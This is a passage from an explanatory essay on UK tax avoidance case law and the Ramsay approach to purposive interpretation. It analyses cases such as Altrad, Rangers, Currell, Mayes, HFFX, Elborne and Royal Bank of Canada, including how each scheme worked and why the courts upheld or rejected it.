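Taxpayers can also create uncertainty by leaving a step unarranged. In *Astall*, taxpayers lent money to trusts in return for securities, sold the securities to a third party and claimed large losses, as Taxation's *Artificial losses* (2009) explains. They had deliberately not looked for a buyer in advance, and according to Maitland Chambers' *John Astall & Graham Edwards v Revenue & Customs Commissioners* (2007), their only reason was to be able to claim that there was no composite transaction. The Special Commissioner found it practically certain that their adviser would find buyers in time, and ignored the possibility that it might not.

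In the Court of Appeal in *Astall*, Lady Justice Arden went a little further, saying that a court can disregard even a real commercial possibility if the parties themselves proceeded on the basis that it should be disregarded. This extends the principle but also sensibly limits it, because the court needs evidence of how the parties behaved. For example, a bank that charges for a risk or buys protection against it has not disregarded that risk.

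### Altrad: selling equipment for three weeks

The scheme in *Altrad* depended on a brief change of ownership rather than a small risk. Under section 11 of the Capital Allowances Act 2001, the price of equipment a trader buys for its trade goes into a pool, and the trader deducts a percentage of the balance from its profits each year. Under section 61, a trader that "ceases to own" equipment must normally take the sale price out of the pool.

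Under the 2006 changes, a business that leased equipment under a long finance lease could add to its pool, broadly, the rent it had to pay and any final value it had guaranteed. A finance lease that followed a sale by the same business automatically counted as "long", even if it lasted only three weeks.

The Court of Appeal worked through an example the companies had supplied. A trader bought equipment for 200 and has deducted 120, which leaves 80 in the pool. It sells the equipment to a bank for its market value of 100 and leases it back at once for a total rent of 5. It also gives the bank a put option, a right to make the trader buy the equipment back for 95.

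| Step | Intended change to the pool | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scheme | | 80 |
| Sale to the bank for 100 | −100 | |
| Leaseback: rent of 5 and guaranteed value of 95 | +100 | 80 |
| Lease ends | 0 | 80 |
| Trader buys the equipment back for 95 | +95 | 175 |

The buy-back price of 95 counted twice. Nothing came out of the pool when the lease ended, because the trader had guaranteed that price, and the trader then added the 95 to the pool as new spending. The money came from the bank's original 100. Altrad signed the documents on 9 December 2010 and had its scaffolding, pumps and tractors back on 30 December, having used them throughout. KPMG estimated in its paper that a £23 million transaction would save about £6.4 million in tax, and there was no obvious reason a company could not repeat it every few weeks.

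The outcome depended on whether the first sale ended the companies' ownership of the equipment, because they could not acquire what they already owned. The Upper Tribunal thought it did, since the bank really was the legal and beneficial owner for three or four weeks. Citibank, by contrast, had never had gilts that Scottish Provident could not immediately take back. The tribunal read section 61 as applying at a particular moment. It also relied on a House of Lords decision that the question of ownership for capital allowances should be "capable of a ready answer". On HMRC's view, a trader that had sold its equipment might still own it because of a plan to buy it back, and its ownership might become uncertain if one party wavered.

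Sir Launcelot Henderson, giving the main judgment in the Court of Appeal, thought that looking at a single moment was the opposite of what the Ramsay approach requires. He gave "ceases to own" its ordinary meaning and noted that several other events in section 61, such as the equipment's destruction or permanent loss, have lasting effects. Nobody would normally say that a machine had ceased to exist if its owner dismantled it and reassembled it the next day. Similarly, the companies had not in any practical sense ceased to own equipment that they kept using and had arranged to get back.

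The comparison with the other events is not very strong. Parliament mentioned permanence in some of them but not in this one, which the Upper Tribunal took as a slight indication that this one doesn't require it. The connection between sections 11 and 61 is a better argument. The allowance stands in for depreciation, and section 61 makes the final adjustment when a trader stops owning the asset. The two sections would work against each other if the pool could grow from 80 to 175 while the same machines wore out in the same factory.

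*Ramsay approach re-affirmed* (2024), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, points out that Sir Launcelot had taken a narrower view of the approach in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Rossendale*. The Supreme Court later reversed that decision, and in *Altrad* he drew heavily on the Supreme Court's reasoning.

### Watts: splitting one price into two

The scheme in *Watts*, marketed by the accountants Grant Thornton, used the relief for gilt strips that Mr Berry had tried to use. In November 2003 the taxpayer, Timothy Watts, bought a strip for £1.5 million with borrowed money. On 19 November he granted an option over it to the trustee of a new trust, of which he was a beneficiary. The trustee paid him £1,338,749 for the option and could then buy the strip for a further £150,400.

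About six days later, the trustee agreed to sell the option to Investec, a bank, for £1,347,049. Investec gave notice to exercise the option at around the same time, and paid Mr Watts the £150,400. The bank had therefore spent nearly £1.5 million on a strip that had cost about the same, and Mr Watts had already received most of that sum through the trustee. He nevertheless claimed a loss of £1,349,600.

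Under paragraph 14A of Schedule 13 to the Finance Act 1996, the loss was the amount by which the price Mr Watts had paid for the strip exceeded "the amount payable on the transfer". He said that only the £150,400 was payable on the transfer. Investec had paid the rest to somebody else, for a different asset, before it had any right to the strip.

In December 2025 the Court of Appeal rejected this argument. Investec could not exercise the option without first buying it, and the parties had fixed both prices in advance as part of one plan to transfer the strip. Mr Watts's barrister argued that "on" was narrower than "for", but accepted that a sum could be payable "on" a transfer without being due at the same time. Lord Justice Miles saw no difficulty in reading the phrase to mean the amount payable in return for the transfer. Cases about when an option passes property did not help to interpret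 the provision, because it concerned the amount payable, not when ownership changed.

Mr Watts also pointed out that other parts of the Schedule contained express anti-avoidance rules but this paragraph did not. That argument would have some force against a judge-made anti-avoidance rule, but it does not prevent a court from deciding what "the amount payable" means.

Lord Justice Miles held that the relief was for real commercial losses. He relied on the paragraph's subject matter, which was a traded security, the ways a holder could realise its value, and the sums paid and payable for it. He found nothing helpful in the legislative history. The Supreme Court had stronger evidence of purpose in *UBS* and *Rossendale*. A "real" loss did not have to come from an actual sale, because the same Schedule treated anyone holding a strip on 5 April as having sold it at market value, and could recognise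 a loss on that basis. Mr Watts's claim would have failed even without a broad statement of purpose, because he had left out most of what the buyer paid. The First-tier Tribunal's figure of £6,300 for his allowable loss stood.

### Describing a transaction without replacing it

A court taking a realistic view chooses between accurate descriptions of what happened, but it may not substitute a different transaction with the same economic result. Suppose a shareholder who needs £100,000 can either sell some shares and pay tax on the gain, or keep them and borrow against them. Either way she has £100,000 to spend, but a court cannot tax the loan as a sale. It might reach a different view if everyone intended from the start that she would never repay the loan and the lender would keep the shares, because "sale" could then accurately describe the arrangement.

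Finance leasing is a hard case for this distinction. A business that sells its machinery to a bank and leases it back has raised money on the security of the machinery, much as if it had taken out a loan. KPMG's paper was titled "Short-term financing", and Altrad kept the equipment on its balance sheet. Sir Launcelot was still willing to accept that a trader ceases to own its equipment in an ordinary leaseback with good commercial reasons, which could not be so if economic equivalence to a loan were enough. He held that the event described in section 61 had not occurred in Altrad's case because the equipment's return after three weeks was planned and had no commercial purpose, and he did not tax Altrad as a borrower.

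He gave some weight to motive, which he thought could be relevant to whether a trader had really ceased to own something. This is hard to reconcile with *Rossendale*, where the judges said the landlords' motive would not have mattered if the leases had really shifted the liability. The short interval and the arranged return are safer grounds, because they concern what happened to the equipment. If motive alone decided such cases, two companies could sign identical leases, use the machinery in the same way and receive different allowances.

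*Campbell v Inland Revenue Commissioners*, which Mr Justice Lewison discussed in *Berry*, shows a court declining to disregard real events. In December 1999 Mr Campbell paid £3.75 million, borrowed from a bank, for loan notes issued by his own new company, which invested the money. Nearly three months later, when the notes were worth £1.5 million, he gave them to his wife. The legislation treated him as having received their market value, and he claimed the difference between that and the price he had paid as a loss. He made the gift entirely for tax reasons, and the Revenue wanted the Special Commissioners to disregard both the purchase and the gift.

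The Commissioners allowed the loss. Unlike Mr Berry, Mr Campbell was worse off, because he no longer had the notes but still owed the bank. Mr Justice Lewison described the purchase and the gift as two real events, separated by several months. The Revenue had accepted that the whole price was paid for the notes and that the gift transferred them, so it could not offer a different description of the facts.

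## The Rangers case and pay routed through trusts

The Revenue lost to Mr Campbell partly because it had already accepted certain facts. In the litigation over Rangers Football Club, HMRC lost twice while arguing about how to describe a loan, then won when it concentrated on an earlier step, the club's payment into a trust.

### From the club to the player

Rangers belonged to the Murray group of companies, which set up a remuneration trust in April 2001 with a trustee company in Jersey. The UK Supreme Court's *RFC 2012 Plc v Advocate General for Scotland* (2017) describes how the club used it. Rangers first agreed a player's after-tax pay with him or his agent. It put part of his pay in an ordinary employment contract and deducted tax from that part. In a side letter, it promised to pay a further sum into the main trust and to recommend that the trustee move this money into a sub-trust in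 the player's name. The player named the relatives who should receive the fund on his death and applied to borrow all of it.

The trustee could have refused, but it created a sub-trust every time an employer paid in. According to HMRC's submissions in the Upper Tribunal's *HMRC v Murray Group Holdings Ltd* (2014), 453 of the 457 payments into sub-trusts led to loans, and everyone who applied for a loan received one. The loans ran for ten years, with the interest added to the debt. The club and the player expected to renew them until he died. His estate would then repay the sub-trust, which held the money for his family, and the debt would reduce the inheritance tax on the estate.

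One player's agent recorded a salary of £8,000 a week (£416,000 a year) and the same amount again through the trust, which the agent converted to "£250,000 per annum net". Rangers undertook to pay £125,000 into the sub-trust every October and February. Since £250,000 is about what remains of £416,000 after income tax at 40%, the player would have taken home about as much as from a taxed salary, and the club would have saved about £166,000 a year. The agent also noted that Rangers would cover any tax the Revenue later claimed from the player.

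Rangers provided more than 80 employees with over £47 million in such loans between 2001 and 2010, according to New Law Journal's *One-nil to HM Revenue & Customs* (2017). Of the group's 108 sub-trusts, 81 were for Rangers players and executives. Tax Journal's *Practical issues outstanding following Rangers* (2017) puts the whole group's contributions at more than £56 million.

Each player was also the "protector" of his sub-trust, with power to change the trustee and the beneficiaries. He could not make himself a beneficiary, but he could hand the role of protector to somebody else, who might then name him. Some foreign players who left the club ended up owning the money outright. After questions from the Jersey regulator, the original trustee began asking borrowers for security. The group then replaced it with a company whose attitude the First-tier Tribunal called "lax".

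### Why HMRC lost in the tribunals

Under the pay-as-you-earn system (PAYE), employers must deduct income tax from their employees' earnings, so HMRC claimed the tax from the group's companies. HMRC's counsel accepted in the First-tier Tribunal that the trusts and loans were not shams. But he argued that "earnings" should include money that an employer put into trust and the trustee then lent to employees, because in practice the employees enjoyed it as their own.

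In October 2012 the tribunal rejected this argument by two votes to one. The majority agreed that they should read "earnings" purposively, but held that they had to respect the trusts and loans as "genuine legal events with real legal effects", a phrase from a 2011 case about life insurance bonds. An employee could expect no more than a loan, which he or his estate would have to repay. The majority also thought that the detailed rules for taxing cheap loans to employees left less room for a broad reading of "earnings".

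The tribunal asked HMRC's counsel whether HMRC would treat the loans as debts when an employee died. Two days later he replied that HMRC preferred not to commit itself. Either answer would have been awkward for HMRC. If it accepted that the debts reduced the employee's estate, it would be conceding that he had received a loan. If it did not, it would come close to alleging that the loans were a sham, which it had said it was not doing.

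Dr Heidi Poon, the dissenting member, thought the evidence did show an orchestrated scheme to pay the employees outright. In her view, a transaction's legal form did not determine how the Ramsay approach applied to it. Doran (2013), in *Unrealistic possibilities*, objected that if repayment was as unreal as she had found, the proper ground was sham. *Scottish Provident* weakens this objection, because it had already allowed courts to disregard a remote risk without finding a sham.

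In the Upper Tribunal, HMRC relied on *Scottish Provident* to argue that nobody expected a trustee to demand repayment during an employee's lifetime. Lord Doherty dismissed this part of its appeal in July 2014. He could correct only errors of law, and he held that the majority had tried to take a realistic view of the facts and had found loans.

### Pay redirected to somebody else

HMRC had also argued in the Upper Tribunal that the employees had directed part of their pay into the trust, but it developed this argument fully only in the Court of Session. With this argument, it no longer had to show that the loans were not really loans. If a builder asks his employer to pay half his wages to his daughter, he has still earned that money, whether she spends it, saves it or lends it back to him, and the employer should deduct tax before paying her.

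The Court of Session accepted the argument in November 2015 and called the scheme "a mere redirection of emoluments or earnings" (Scottish Legal News, *Scheme set up for executives and players of former Rangers Football Club*). "Emoluments" is the older statutory word for earnings. The redirection took place when the employer paid the main trust. What happened to the money afterwards "had no bearing on the liability" (Tax Journal, *Trust arrangements and earnings*).

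Lawyers disagreed about whether this was new. Cooper and Granville-George, of the law firm Osborne Clarke, described a new principle that put substance over form. Tax Journal's *The Court of Session judgment* called it a classic application of *Smyth v Stretton* (1904). In that case, an employer paid money into a retirement fund for its employees, and the court held that the payments were taxable immediately because they were part of each employee's salary, used in a way he had agreed to.

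### Lord Hodge's reading of the charge

The company that had owned the club, by then in liquidation, appealed to the Supreme Court, which unanimously dismissed the appeal in July 2017. The company's counsel argued that money paid to a third party counts as an employee's earnings only if the employee already has a right to it and chooses to send it elsewhere. On this view, the money paid into the trust was not the players' earnings, because they had never had a right to it.

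Lord Hodge looked for this condition in the legislation and did not find it. The charge falls on money paid as a reward for work. Section 13 of the Income Tax (Earnings and Pensions) Act 2003 taxes the person "to whose employment the earnings relate", whoever receives the money. Section 18 treats money earnings as received when somebody pays them or when "a person", not necessarily the employee, becomes entitled to them. Section 62 defines earnings as:

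- any salary, wages or fee;
- any gratuity, profit or incidental benefit "obtained by the employee", if it is money or money's worth;
- anything else that is an emolument of the employment.

Only the item about gratuities and benefits specifies who must receive them. Lord Hodge also saw no purpose in taxing an employee's salary but not a further sum that the employer agrees to pay to the employee's "spouse or aunt Agatha" as part of the same remuneration.

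He recognised that some payments to third parties fall outside the charge on earnings. An employer may buy a benefit that the employee cannot turn into money, such as the use of a house, and such benefits have their own tax rules. An employer may also pay into a fund that an employee will receive only if some condition is met. In a 1935 case, an employee would have lost his interest in such a fund if the company had dismissed him for misconduct. The court held that he had earnings when he received the investments, not when the company paid into the fund.

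The idea that employees must have the money at their disposal came from *Garforth v Newsmith Stainless Ltd* (1979). A company had credited bonuses to the accounts of two directors, who left the money there. The judge held that the company had paid the bonuses, because placing money "unreservedly at the disposal" of directors is equivalent to payment. In *Sempra Metals* (2008), the Special Commissioners turned this remark into a requirement. They held that a company had not paid its employees' bonuses when it sent the money to trusts, because the employees were not free to use it as they liked.

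This does not follow, because even if money at an employee's disposal counts as paid, the employer may still be able to pay in other ways, including by giving the money to somebody else. HMRC had contributed to the mistake by citing *Garforth* in *Sempra* as if it stated a principle. Lord Hodge held that *Sempra* was wrong and that a judge's gloss (a paraphrase suited to the facts of one case) cannot replace the words of the statute. Lawyers had made much the same mistake with Lord Hoffmann's distinction between commercial and legal concepts.

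Lord Hodge found that the payments into the main trust were part of the players' pay. The club had negotiated them as pay, the players could borrow the money whenever they wanted, and their chosen relatives would eventually benefit. In one side letter, Rangers had promised to pay the employee the same sum free of tax if the trustee did not fund his sub-trust. The executives had no contractual right to their bonuses, but the club still paid the bonuses in return for their work. The special rules for employee loans did not change this, because applying them as well would tax the employee twice on part of the same earnings.

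### How much of this is the Ramsay approach

Hodge (2017), in *The RFC case, tax avoidance schemes and statutory interpretation*, a lecture given five months after the judgment, said the case differed from some of the earlier ones because Rangers had not sent money round in a circle or inserted a pointless step to take a payment outside the tax charge. The main question was whether pay was taxable only if the employee himself received it. The scheme relied on the assumption that it was, which Hodge called an "own goal".

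Most of the judgment therefore concerns what the provision covers, which is the first part of the test in *Barclays Mercantile*. Even there, purpose mattered less than in *UBS*, where Lord Reed read "provision" more narrowly than its ordinary meaning. In *Rangers*, it was the taxpayer who needed the court to read a limit into the words. A fairly literal judge could have found for HMRC on sections 13, 18 and 62 alone, and the purpose mainly confirmed that there was no reason to add a limit.

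The realistic view of the facts mattered more for showing that the payments into the trust were pay. A company may pay money to a trust for many reasons, so Lord Hodge looked at what the club had negotiated and how the parties meant the scheme to work. He relied on *Scottish Provident* to disregard the chance that the trustee would refuse to cooperate. His approach is hard to reconcile with the Court of Session's statement that what happened to the money later had no bearing on the tax. The better view is that the tax fell on the payment into the main trust, and the loans helped to show what that payment was for.

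Blackwell (2017), in *RFC 2012 Plc v Advocate General for Scotland*, thought the judgment's broad principles too obvious for anyone to dispute, but their application "suspect". Blackwell also thought the judgment pointed to future ways of avoiding tax. The exception for conditional funds may be an example, since an employer could try to postpone tax by deliberately making its employees' rights uncertain.

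### Currell and the genuine loan

HMRC tried to extend *Rangers* in *The Commissioners for HMRC v MR Currell Limited* (2026), which the Court of Appeal decided in April 2026. The company did painting and decorating. Mark Currell and his wife Kimberly were directors, and each owned about 31% of the shares. Mark Currell took a salary of less than £5,000 a year.

In November 2010 the company paid £800,000 to a new employee benefit trust, which lent it to Mr Currell for five years, interest-free in normal circumstances. He used it to buy shares in the company from his wife, who lent the £800,000 back to the company. The First-tier Tribunal found that all these steps were "prewired" and that the money was bound to return to the company, which needed it as working capital.

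But the tribunal also found that Mr Currell had a real obligation to repay the loan and enough money to do so. He missed the 2015 deadline because HMRC had already claimed tax on the £800,000, and there was a concern that if he repaid it and the trust used it for bonuses, those would be taxed too. There was no evidence that the company would otherwise have paid him the money as salary. The tribunal still found for HMRC, because the trustee had made the loan only in recognition of his work. The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision in 2024.

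Lady Justice Falk dismissed HMRC's appeal, and the other two judges agreed. In *Rangers*, the taxpayer had accepted in the Supreme Court that the trust payments were remuneration and disputed only whether they were taxable when they went to a third party. In *Currell*, both sides accepted that pay can go to a third party, and the question was whether the £800,000 was pay. She also identified several differences between the facts of the two cases.

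| | Rangers players | Mr Currell |
|---|---|---|
| Connection with pay | Agreed when the club hired them | Did not replace any pay |
| Repayment | Not expected until death | Due after five years |
| Security for the loan | None | A charge over his shares |
| Beneficiaries of the trust | Relatives the player chose | The company's employees and their relatives |
| Influence over the trust | Player was protector and could change the trustee | Independent trustee |

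HMRC argued that the loan was a reward for Mr Currell's work, that the company had paid the trust to fund the loan, and that the payment was therefore also a reward for his work. Lady Justice Falk called this a non sequitur. The company's reason for paying the trust did not determine whether the money was pay.

Her example was *Wilkins v Rogerson*, a Court of Appeal case about an employer who gave its staff clothes for Christmas. Mr Rogerson chose a suit, and the employer paid the tailor £14 15s for it. The suit was a reward for his work, and the payment to the tailor funded it, so on HMRC's reasoning he should have paid tax on £14 15s. The court taxed him on only £5, the suit's second-hand value, because he had received a suit and not the money. Similarly, Mr Currell had received a loan of £800,000, which he owed in full, and the law already had separate rules for taxing the benefit of cheap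 loans to employees.

The redirection argument succeeded in *Rangers* because the players had bargained for a sum of money and agreed to have it sent to a trust, whereas Mr Rogerson had never bargained for £14 15s. If he had agreed to give up that much of his wages and have his employer pay the tailor instead, the payment would have been his earnings.

HMRC also argued that the arrangement gave an underpaid director tax-free access to £800,000. Its suspicion was understandable, since Mrs Currell could demand repayment from the company at any time and the couple could then spend the money. But Lady Justice Falk pointed out that Mrs Currell would have had the money sooner if she had never lent it to the company. The director's low salary did not prove that the £800,000 was earnings, because many owners take small salaries and leave their wealth in the business.

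She accepted that a loan might count as earnings if it was a sham or if nobody ever intended the borrower to repay it. She refused to go further, partly because of the effect on ordinary arrangements. If an employer funded another company in its group to lend staff money for season tickets, HMRC's argument would make the whole amount taxable as earnings, although a direct loan from the employer would not be. She added that the obvious realistic view of Mr Currell's loan might be that the company itself had lent him the money. Combining the planned steps in this way would have helped the taxpayer.

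Lady Justice Falk warned HMRC against "over-reach" and the risks it poses to legal certainty. She also noted that if the company had acted a short time later, the loan would have been taxable under Part 7A of the 2003 Act, which Parliament added in 2011 to deal with disguised pay. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court refused HMRC permission to appeal because the application did not raise an arguable point of law, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Commissioners for His Majesty’s Revenue and Customs v M R Currell Limited*.

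## Where purposive reading stops

HMRC lost *Currell* on the facts, because the transaction, viewed realistically, was a genuine loan. In other cases, the provision itself has stopped HMRC from getting the result it wanted from a purposive reading. This has happened where Parliament taxed by formula, where it chose a term with a fixed legal meaning, where it told courts to treat something untrue as true, and where it adopted words agreed with another country.

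### A code that taxes by formula

David Mayes used a scheme called SHIPS 2, built on second-hand life insurance policies. Such policies are largely investments. The holder pays a premium, which the insurer invests, and can take money out early. The Income and Corporation Taxes Act 1988 taxed the profit under a self-contained code.

Under the code, a formula determined how much of an early withdrawal was profit. For each year of the policy, the holder could set one-twentieth of the premium against the money withdrawn, and the rest of the withdrawal counted as a gain. In an example from the High Court's *Mayes v HM Revenue & Customs* (2009), somebody who takes out 80% of a policy's value in the second year can set only 10% of the premium against it, so most of the "gain" is the holder's own money. To make up for this, if the final calculation at the end of the policy produced a loss, an individual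 could deduct it from income taxed at the higher rate, up to the amount of the earlier gains.

The SHIPS 2 scheme gave the gain to a foreign company, which owed no UK tax on it, and the deduction to Mr Mayes. In April 2002 a Jersey resident took out two bonds, each a bundle of policies, and on 6 March 2003 transferred them to a Luxembourg company. The next day the company paid £375,000 into each policy in the first bond and £50,000 into each policy in the second. On 31 March it withdrew all this money. The bonds then passed through a partnership to Mr Mayes, and in February 2004 he cashed them in.

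For one of the larger policies, ignoring the small original premium, the formula worked like this:

| Event | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays in £375,000 and withdraws it | £375,000 − £18,750 (one-twentieth of the premium) | Gain of £356,250, untaxed |
| Mr Mayes ends the policy | £375,000 withdrawn − £375,000 premium − £356,250 earlier gain | Loss of £356,250, deductible |

Nobody had lost £356,250. According to Craggs (2011), in *SHIPS 2*, Mr Mayes claimed a total deduction of £1.8 million.

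HMRC argued that the payment and the withdrawal were a single self-cancelling transaction with no commercial content, so that for tax purposes nothing had happened. The Special Commissioner agreed, but Mrs Justice Proudman reversed the decision in the High Court. The Act expressly taxed gains "to be treated in accordance with this Chapter as arising", which meant gains produced by the calculation. It therefore taxed arithmetical differences, whereas in *Ramsay* Lord Wilberforce could say that Parliament had taxed only real gains.

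HMRC suggested another purpose, which was to collect the right amount of tax over the life of each policy, even if the wrong people sometimes paid it. The judge found that the code did not achieve this either. A holder who withdrew money while living abroad and then moved to the UK could deduct a loss that corresponded to an untaxed gain. Someone who withdrew money in the UK and then had to emigrate paid the tax but lost the later deduction. The deduction depended on an earlier "chargeable event", which the Act defined without requiring anyone to pay tax.

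The Court of Appeal upheld her decision in April 2011. According to Craggs, the judges thought the provisions too artificial and complex to be read purposively. They called the payment and withdrawal "genuine legal events with real legal effects", a phrase the tribunal majority in the Rangers case borrowed the next year. Lord Justice Toulson found the result unattractive for other taxpayers and for society, but the court left the remedy to Parliament. The Supreme Court refused HMRC permission to appeal.

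HMRC's suggested purpose had some merit. The cap on the deduction makes sense mainly as a way of compensating for an earlier overcharge, and nobody had overcharged the Luxembourg company. But if the court had required an earlier tax bill, it would also have denied the deduction to people who had moved to the UK with no avoidance scheme in mind, even though the words of the Act plainly covered them.

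A formula does not always protect a scheme. The companies in *Altrad* lost even though the equipment pool was also a formula, because the allowance is a substitute for the depreciation of actual machines. The insurance code had no comparable link between its "gains" and anyone's profit.

Mr Mayes also claimed a capital loss, because he had paid more than £133,000 for bonds with a surrender value of less than £1,800. The legislation allowed only what he had given "wholly and exclusively" for the bonds. HMRC said that nearly all the money was a fee for taking part in the scheme, and a third of it had gone straight to a promoter. The High Court sent the question back to the Special Commissioner for findings of fact. A court can take a realistic view of what a buyer pays for, even when the other half of the scheme depends on a formula.

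### A legal right the partners did not have

HFFX LLP was a partnership whose members designed software for high-frequency currency trading. Each year its managing member, Alexander Gerko, worked out how much of the profit each individual member could receive. The individual got the first £100,000 and half of the rest, and the other half went to GSA Member Ltd (GSAM), a company that was also a member of the partnership. Out of a potential £1 million, £550,000 went to the individual and £450,000 to GSAM.

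GSAM paid corporation tax on its share, at a much lower rate than the individuals' income tax. It invested what was left and, over the next three years, passed the proceeds to the members whom Mr Gerko recommended. GSAM could refuse his recommendations but never did. Mr Gerko sometimes changed them, and when one member left on bad terms, his award went to the other members and towards HFFX's legal costs of dealing with him. The tribunals found that avoiding tax was a main object of the plan, though it also gave members a reason to stay and to behave.

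HMRC wanted to tax the members on GSAM's share in the year HFFX earned it. Under section 850 of the Income Tax (Trading and Other Income) Act 2005, a partner's taxable share follows the firm's "profit-sharing arrangements" during the period, which the section defines as "the rights of the partners to share in the profits". HMRC argued that the section was meant to tax partners on how profits were divided in commercial reality, and that in reality a member would receive the money unless somebody decided otherwise.

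Lord Sales, writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court, rejected this in *Commissioners for His Majesty’s Revenue and Customs v HFFX LLP* (2026). He thought HMRC's statement of the purpose was "too general and abstract" and not tied to the words Parliament had used to impose the charge. He drew the purpose instead from the rules around section 850. Income tax law looks through a partnership and taxes the partners, so all of a year's profit has to belong to one partner or another for that year. The Act has no procedure for revising the division later. Contractual rights during the year make the division definite, whereas a good prospect of receiving something from GSAM over the next three years does not.

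He also relied on the background in partnership law. A partner may be entitled to a share of profit but have to leave the money in the business, and that partner still owes tax on the share. Section 850 is therefore about who is entitled to the profit, and GSAM was entitled to its part.

Lord Sales concluded that the section applies according to the "determinate legal concepts" to which its words refer. These are statutory terms, such as a contractual right, with a fixed legal meaning that commercial reality does not displace. This sounds like Lord Hoffmann's old category of legal concepts, but Lord Sales interpreted the section first and found that it needed the ordinary legal meaning of "rights", rather than beginning by classifying the word. In *BlueCrest*, a 2023 case about a similar plan, Sir Launcelot Henderson had accepted that even "right" might have a wider meaning where a statute's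 purpose required it.

Courts have given other legal terms a practical meaning, as with "entitled to possession" in *Rossendale*. In *Hargreaves Property Holdings* (2024), a UK company acquired the right to some interest payments shortly before the borrower made them, and kept almost none of the money. The Court of Appeal held that the company was not "beneficially entitled" to the interest for the purposes of an exemption from withholding tax.

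Lord Sales added that every part of HFFX's plan shared its commercial purpose, so a court could not justifiably ignore any of it. He hardly needed this further reason, because if section 850 requires a contractual right, the members lacked one whether or not the plan helped to keep them at the firm. Advisers may take the remark as a sign that a commercial purpose protects a scheme, which would bring back part of Lord Brightman's test.

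The members still had to pay income tax. Section 687 of the same Act taxes income "from any source" that no other provision charges, and the members argued that a payment GSAM was free to withhold had no source. The UK Supreme Court compared the payments with those in a 1940s Court of Appeal case, in which trustees could add capital to a woman's income so that she could go on living in comfort. Each extra payment became her income when the trustees decided to make it. GSAM was not making gifts either, because it had to use its discretion rationally and for the purpose for which it was given. The court held that the members' rights under the partnership deed, combined with decisions in their favour, were a source.

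So the members owed income tax on money that GSAM had already paid corporation tax on. Although HMRC's purposive argument failed, the tax plan failed too, because Parliament had written a provision broad enough to cover the payments on an ordinary reading.

### A fiction taken no further than its words

Tax statutes often contain deeming provisions, which require a court to treat something as true when it is not. A realistic view of the facts is of limited help in applying these provisions, because they are meant to depart from the facts. The difficulty is deciding how much else the court must treat as true as a result.

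Leslie Elborne owned the Old Rectory in Seaton, Rutland. In 2003 she entered into a home loan scheme, a common way to take the value of a house out of its owner's estate for inheritance tax while the owner went on living there. She sold the house to the trustees of one trust, the life settlement, which gave her the right to live in it. They paid with a promissory note, a written promise to pay her £1.8 million. She then gave the note to the trustees of a second trust, for her children, from which she could not benefit. She lived in the house rent-free until she died in January 2011.

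According to the Upper Tribunal in *Executors of Mrs Leslie Vivienne Elborne v The Commissioners for HMRC*, the executors' case dealt separately with the house, the debt and the note.

| Item | Position after 2003 | Treatment at her death |
|---|---|---|
| House | Held by the life settlement | Counted as hers, because she had the right to live there |
| Debt of £1.8 million | Owed by the life settlement | Deducted from the value of her estate |
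| Note | Held by the children's trust | Outside her estate, because she gave it away more than seven years earlier |

A deeming provision put the house back into Mrs Elborne's estate by treating her, because of her right under the trust, as the owner of the trust's property. HMRC's best argument relied on section 103 of the Finance Act 1986, which restricts the deduction of some debts that the deceased incurred in return for property they had once owned. The First-tier Tribunal held that the section ruled out the deduction. But the trustees had issued the £1.8 million note, and Mrs Elborne had never owed anybody that money. To apply section 103, a court would have to treat her as the borrower as well as the owner.

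The Upper Tribunal found for the executors in February 2025. Solicitors Journal's *Elborne v HMRC* reports that the Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed HMRC's appeal on 13 July 2026, in a judgment by Sir Launcelot Henderson. The scheme saved the estate nearly £700,000, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *Home and Dry*.

The First-tier Tribunal's result has some appeal, because Mrs Elborne still had the use of the same house, while her children's trust had a claim worth £1.8 million that had cost her nothing to create. Parliament evidently wanted section 103 to stop people shrinking their estates with debts of that kind. But the section refers to debts the person had incurred, and the fiction about ownership had a narrower purpose, which was to tax people on trust property they enjoyed as if it were their own. The ruling may matter for other families. Wilsons' *HMRC challenge to "home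 loan" double trust scheme to avoid inheritance tax* (2026) explains that people stopped setting up these schemes after new disclosure rules in 2004, but that many remain in place.

### Words agreed with another country

The taxpayer in the UK Supreme Court case *Royal Bank of Canada v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2025) had not used an avoidance scheme. The bank had lent money to Sulpetro, a Canadian company with an interest in the Buchan oil field in the North Sea. The British government granted oil licences only to UK companies, so Sulpetro's subsidiary, Sulpetro (UK), held the licence for a 12.7% share of the field. The parent provided all the money and equipment and received all the oil.

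In 1986 BP bought the subsidiary and took over the parent's role. As part of the deal, it promised to pay Sulpetro half of any amount by which the price of oil exceeded $20 a barrel, after certain deductions. With oil at $60, the payment was roughly $20 a barrel. Sulpetro went into receivership the next year, and in 1993 a court in Alberta transferred the right to these payments to the bank for one Canadian dollar. Sulpetro still owed the bank about C$185 million.

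Canada taxed the payments, and in 2014 HMRC decided that the UK could tax them too under a 1978 treaty between the two countries. Article 6 lets a country tax income from immovable property in its territory, and defines that property to include the right to receive payments "as consideration for the working of, or the right to work", natural resources. HMRC therefore had to show that Sulpetro had held a right to work the Buchan field and had passed it to BP. Two tribunals agreed with HMRC, but the Court of Appeal ruled against it, as did the Supreme Court in February 2025, by four votes to one.

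Lady Rose, for the majority, held that only the subsidiary had the right to work the field, and that Sulpetro's right to make the subsidiary work it was a different right. The government had required this structure, so HMRC could not ask a court to disregard it. She added that the treaty divides taxing rights between two countries and does not decide whether income escapes tax. What one country gives up the other can tax, so a court has no reason to presume that the boundary lies in the UK's favour.

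Her strongest argument came from Article 13 of the treaty, which expressly covered gains on selling rights to oil and gains on shares in companies whose value came from such rights. Negotiators who spelled that out are unlikely to have relied on a general phrase about immovable property to cover the more remote case of a former investor's continuing share of the oil price.

Lord Briggs dissented. He started from Mr Justice Ribeiro's sentence in *Arrowtown* and said that the Ramsay approach is not "some magic weapon with which to defeat tax avoidance". Courts read every statute and treaty purposively. They take a realistic view of a transaction because the rule's drafters can be presumed to have wanted that. He therefore saw no reason to view the oil arrangements less realistically just because they involved no avoidance.

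In his view, Article 6 gives a country the first claim on income closely connected with its land. This explains why the article covers farm animals and equipment, which people would not normally call immovable. He accepted that the article's wording, not this purpose, has to settle how close the connection must be. But the wording contained none of the limits the Court of Appeal had found in it, such as a requirement that the recipient of the payments still have an interest in the land. With such limits, an owner could transfer its rights to a subsidiary for a nominal sum, have the subsidiary sell them for a share of the oil revenue, and take the payments outside the article.

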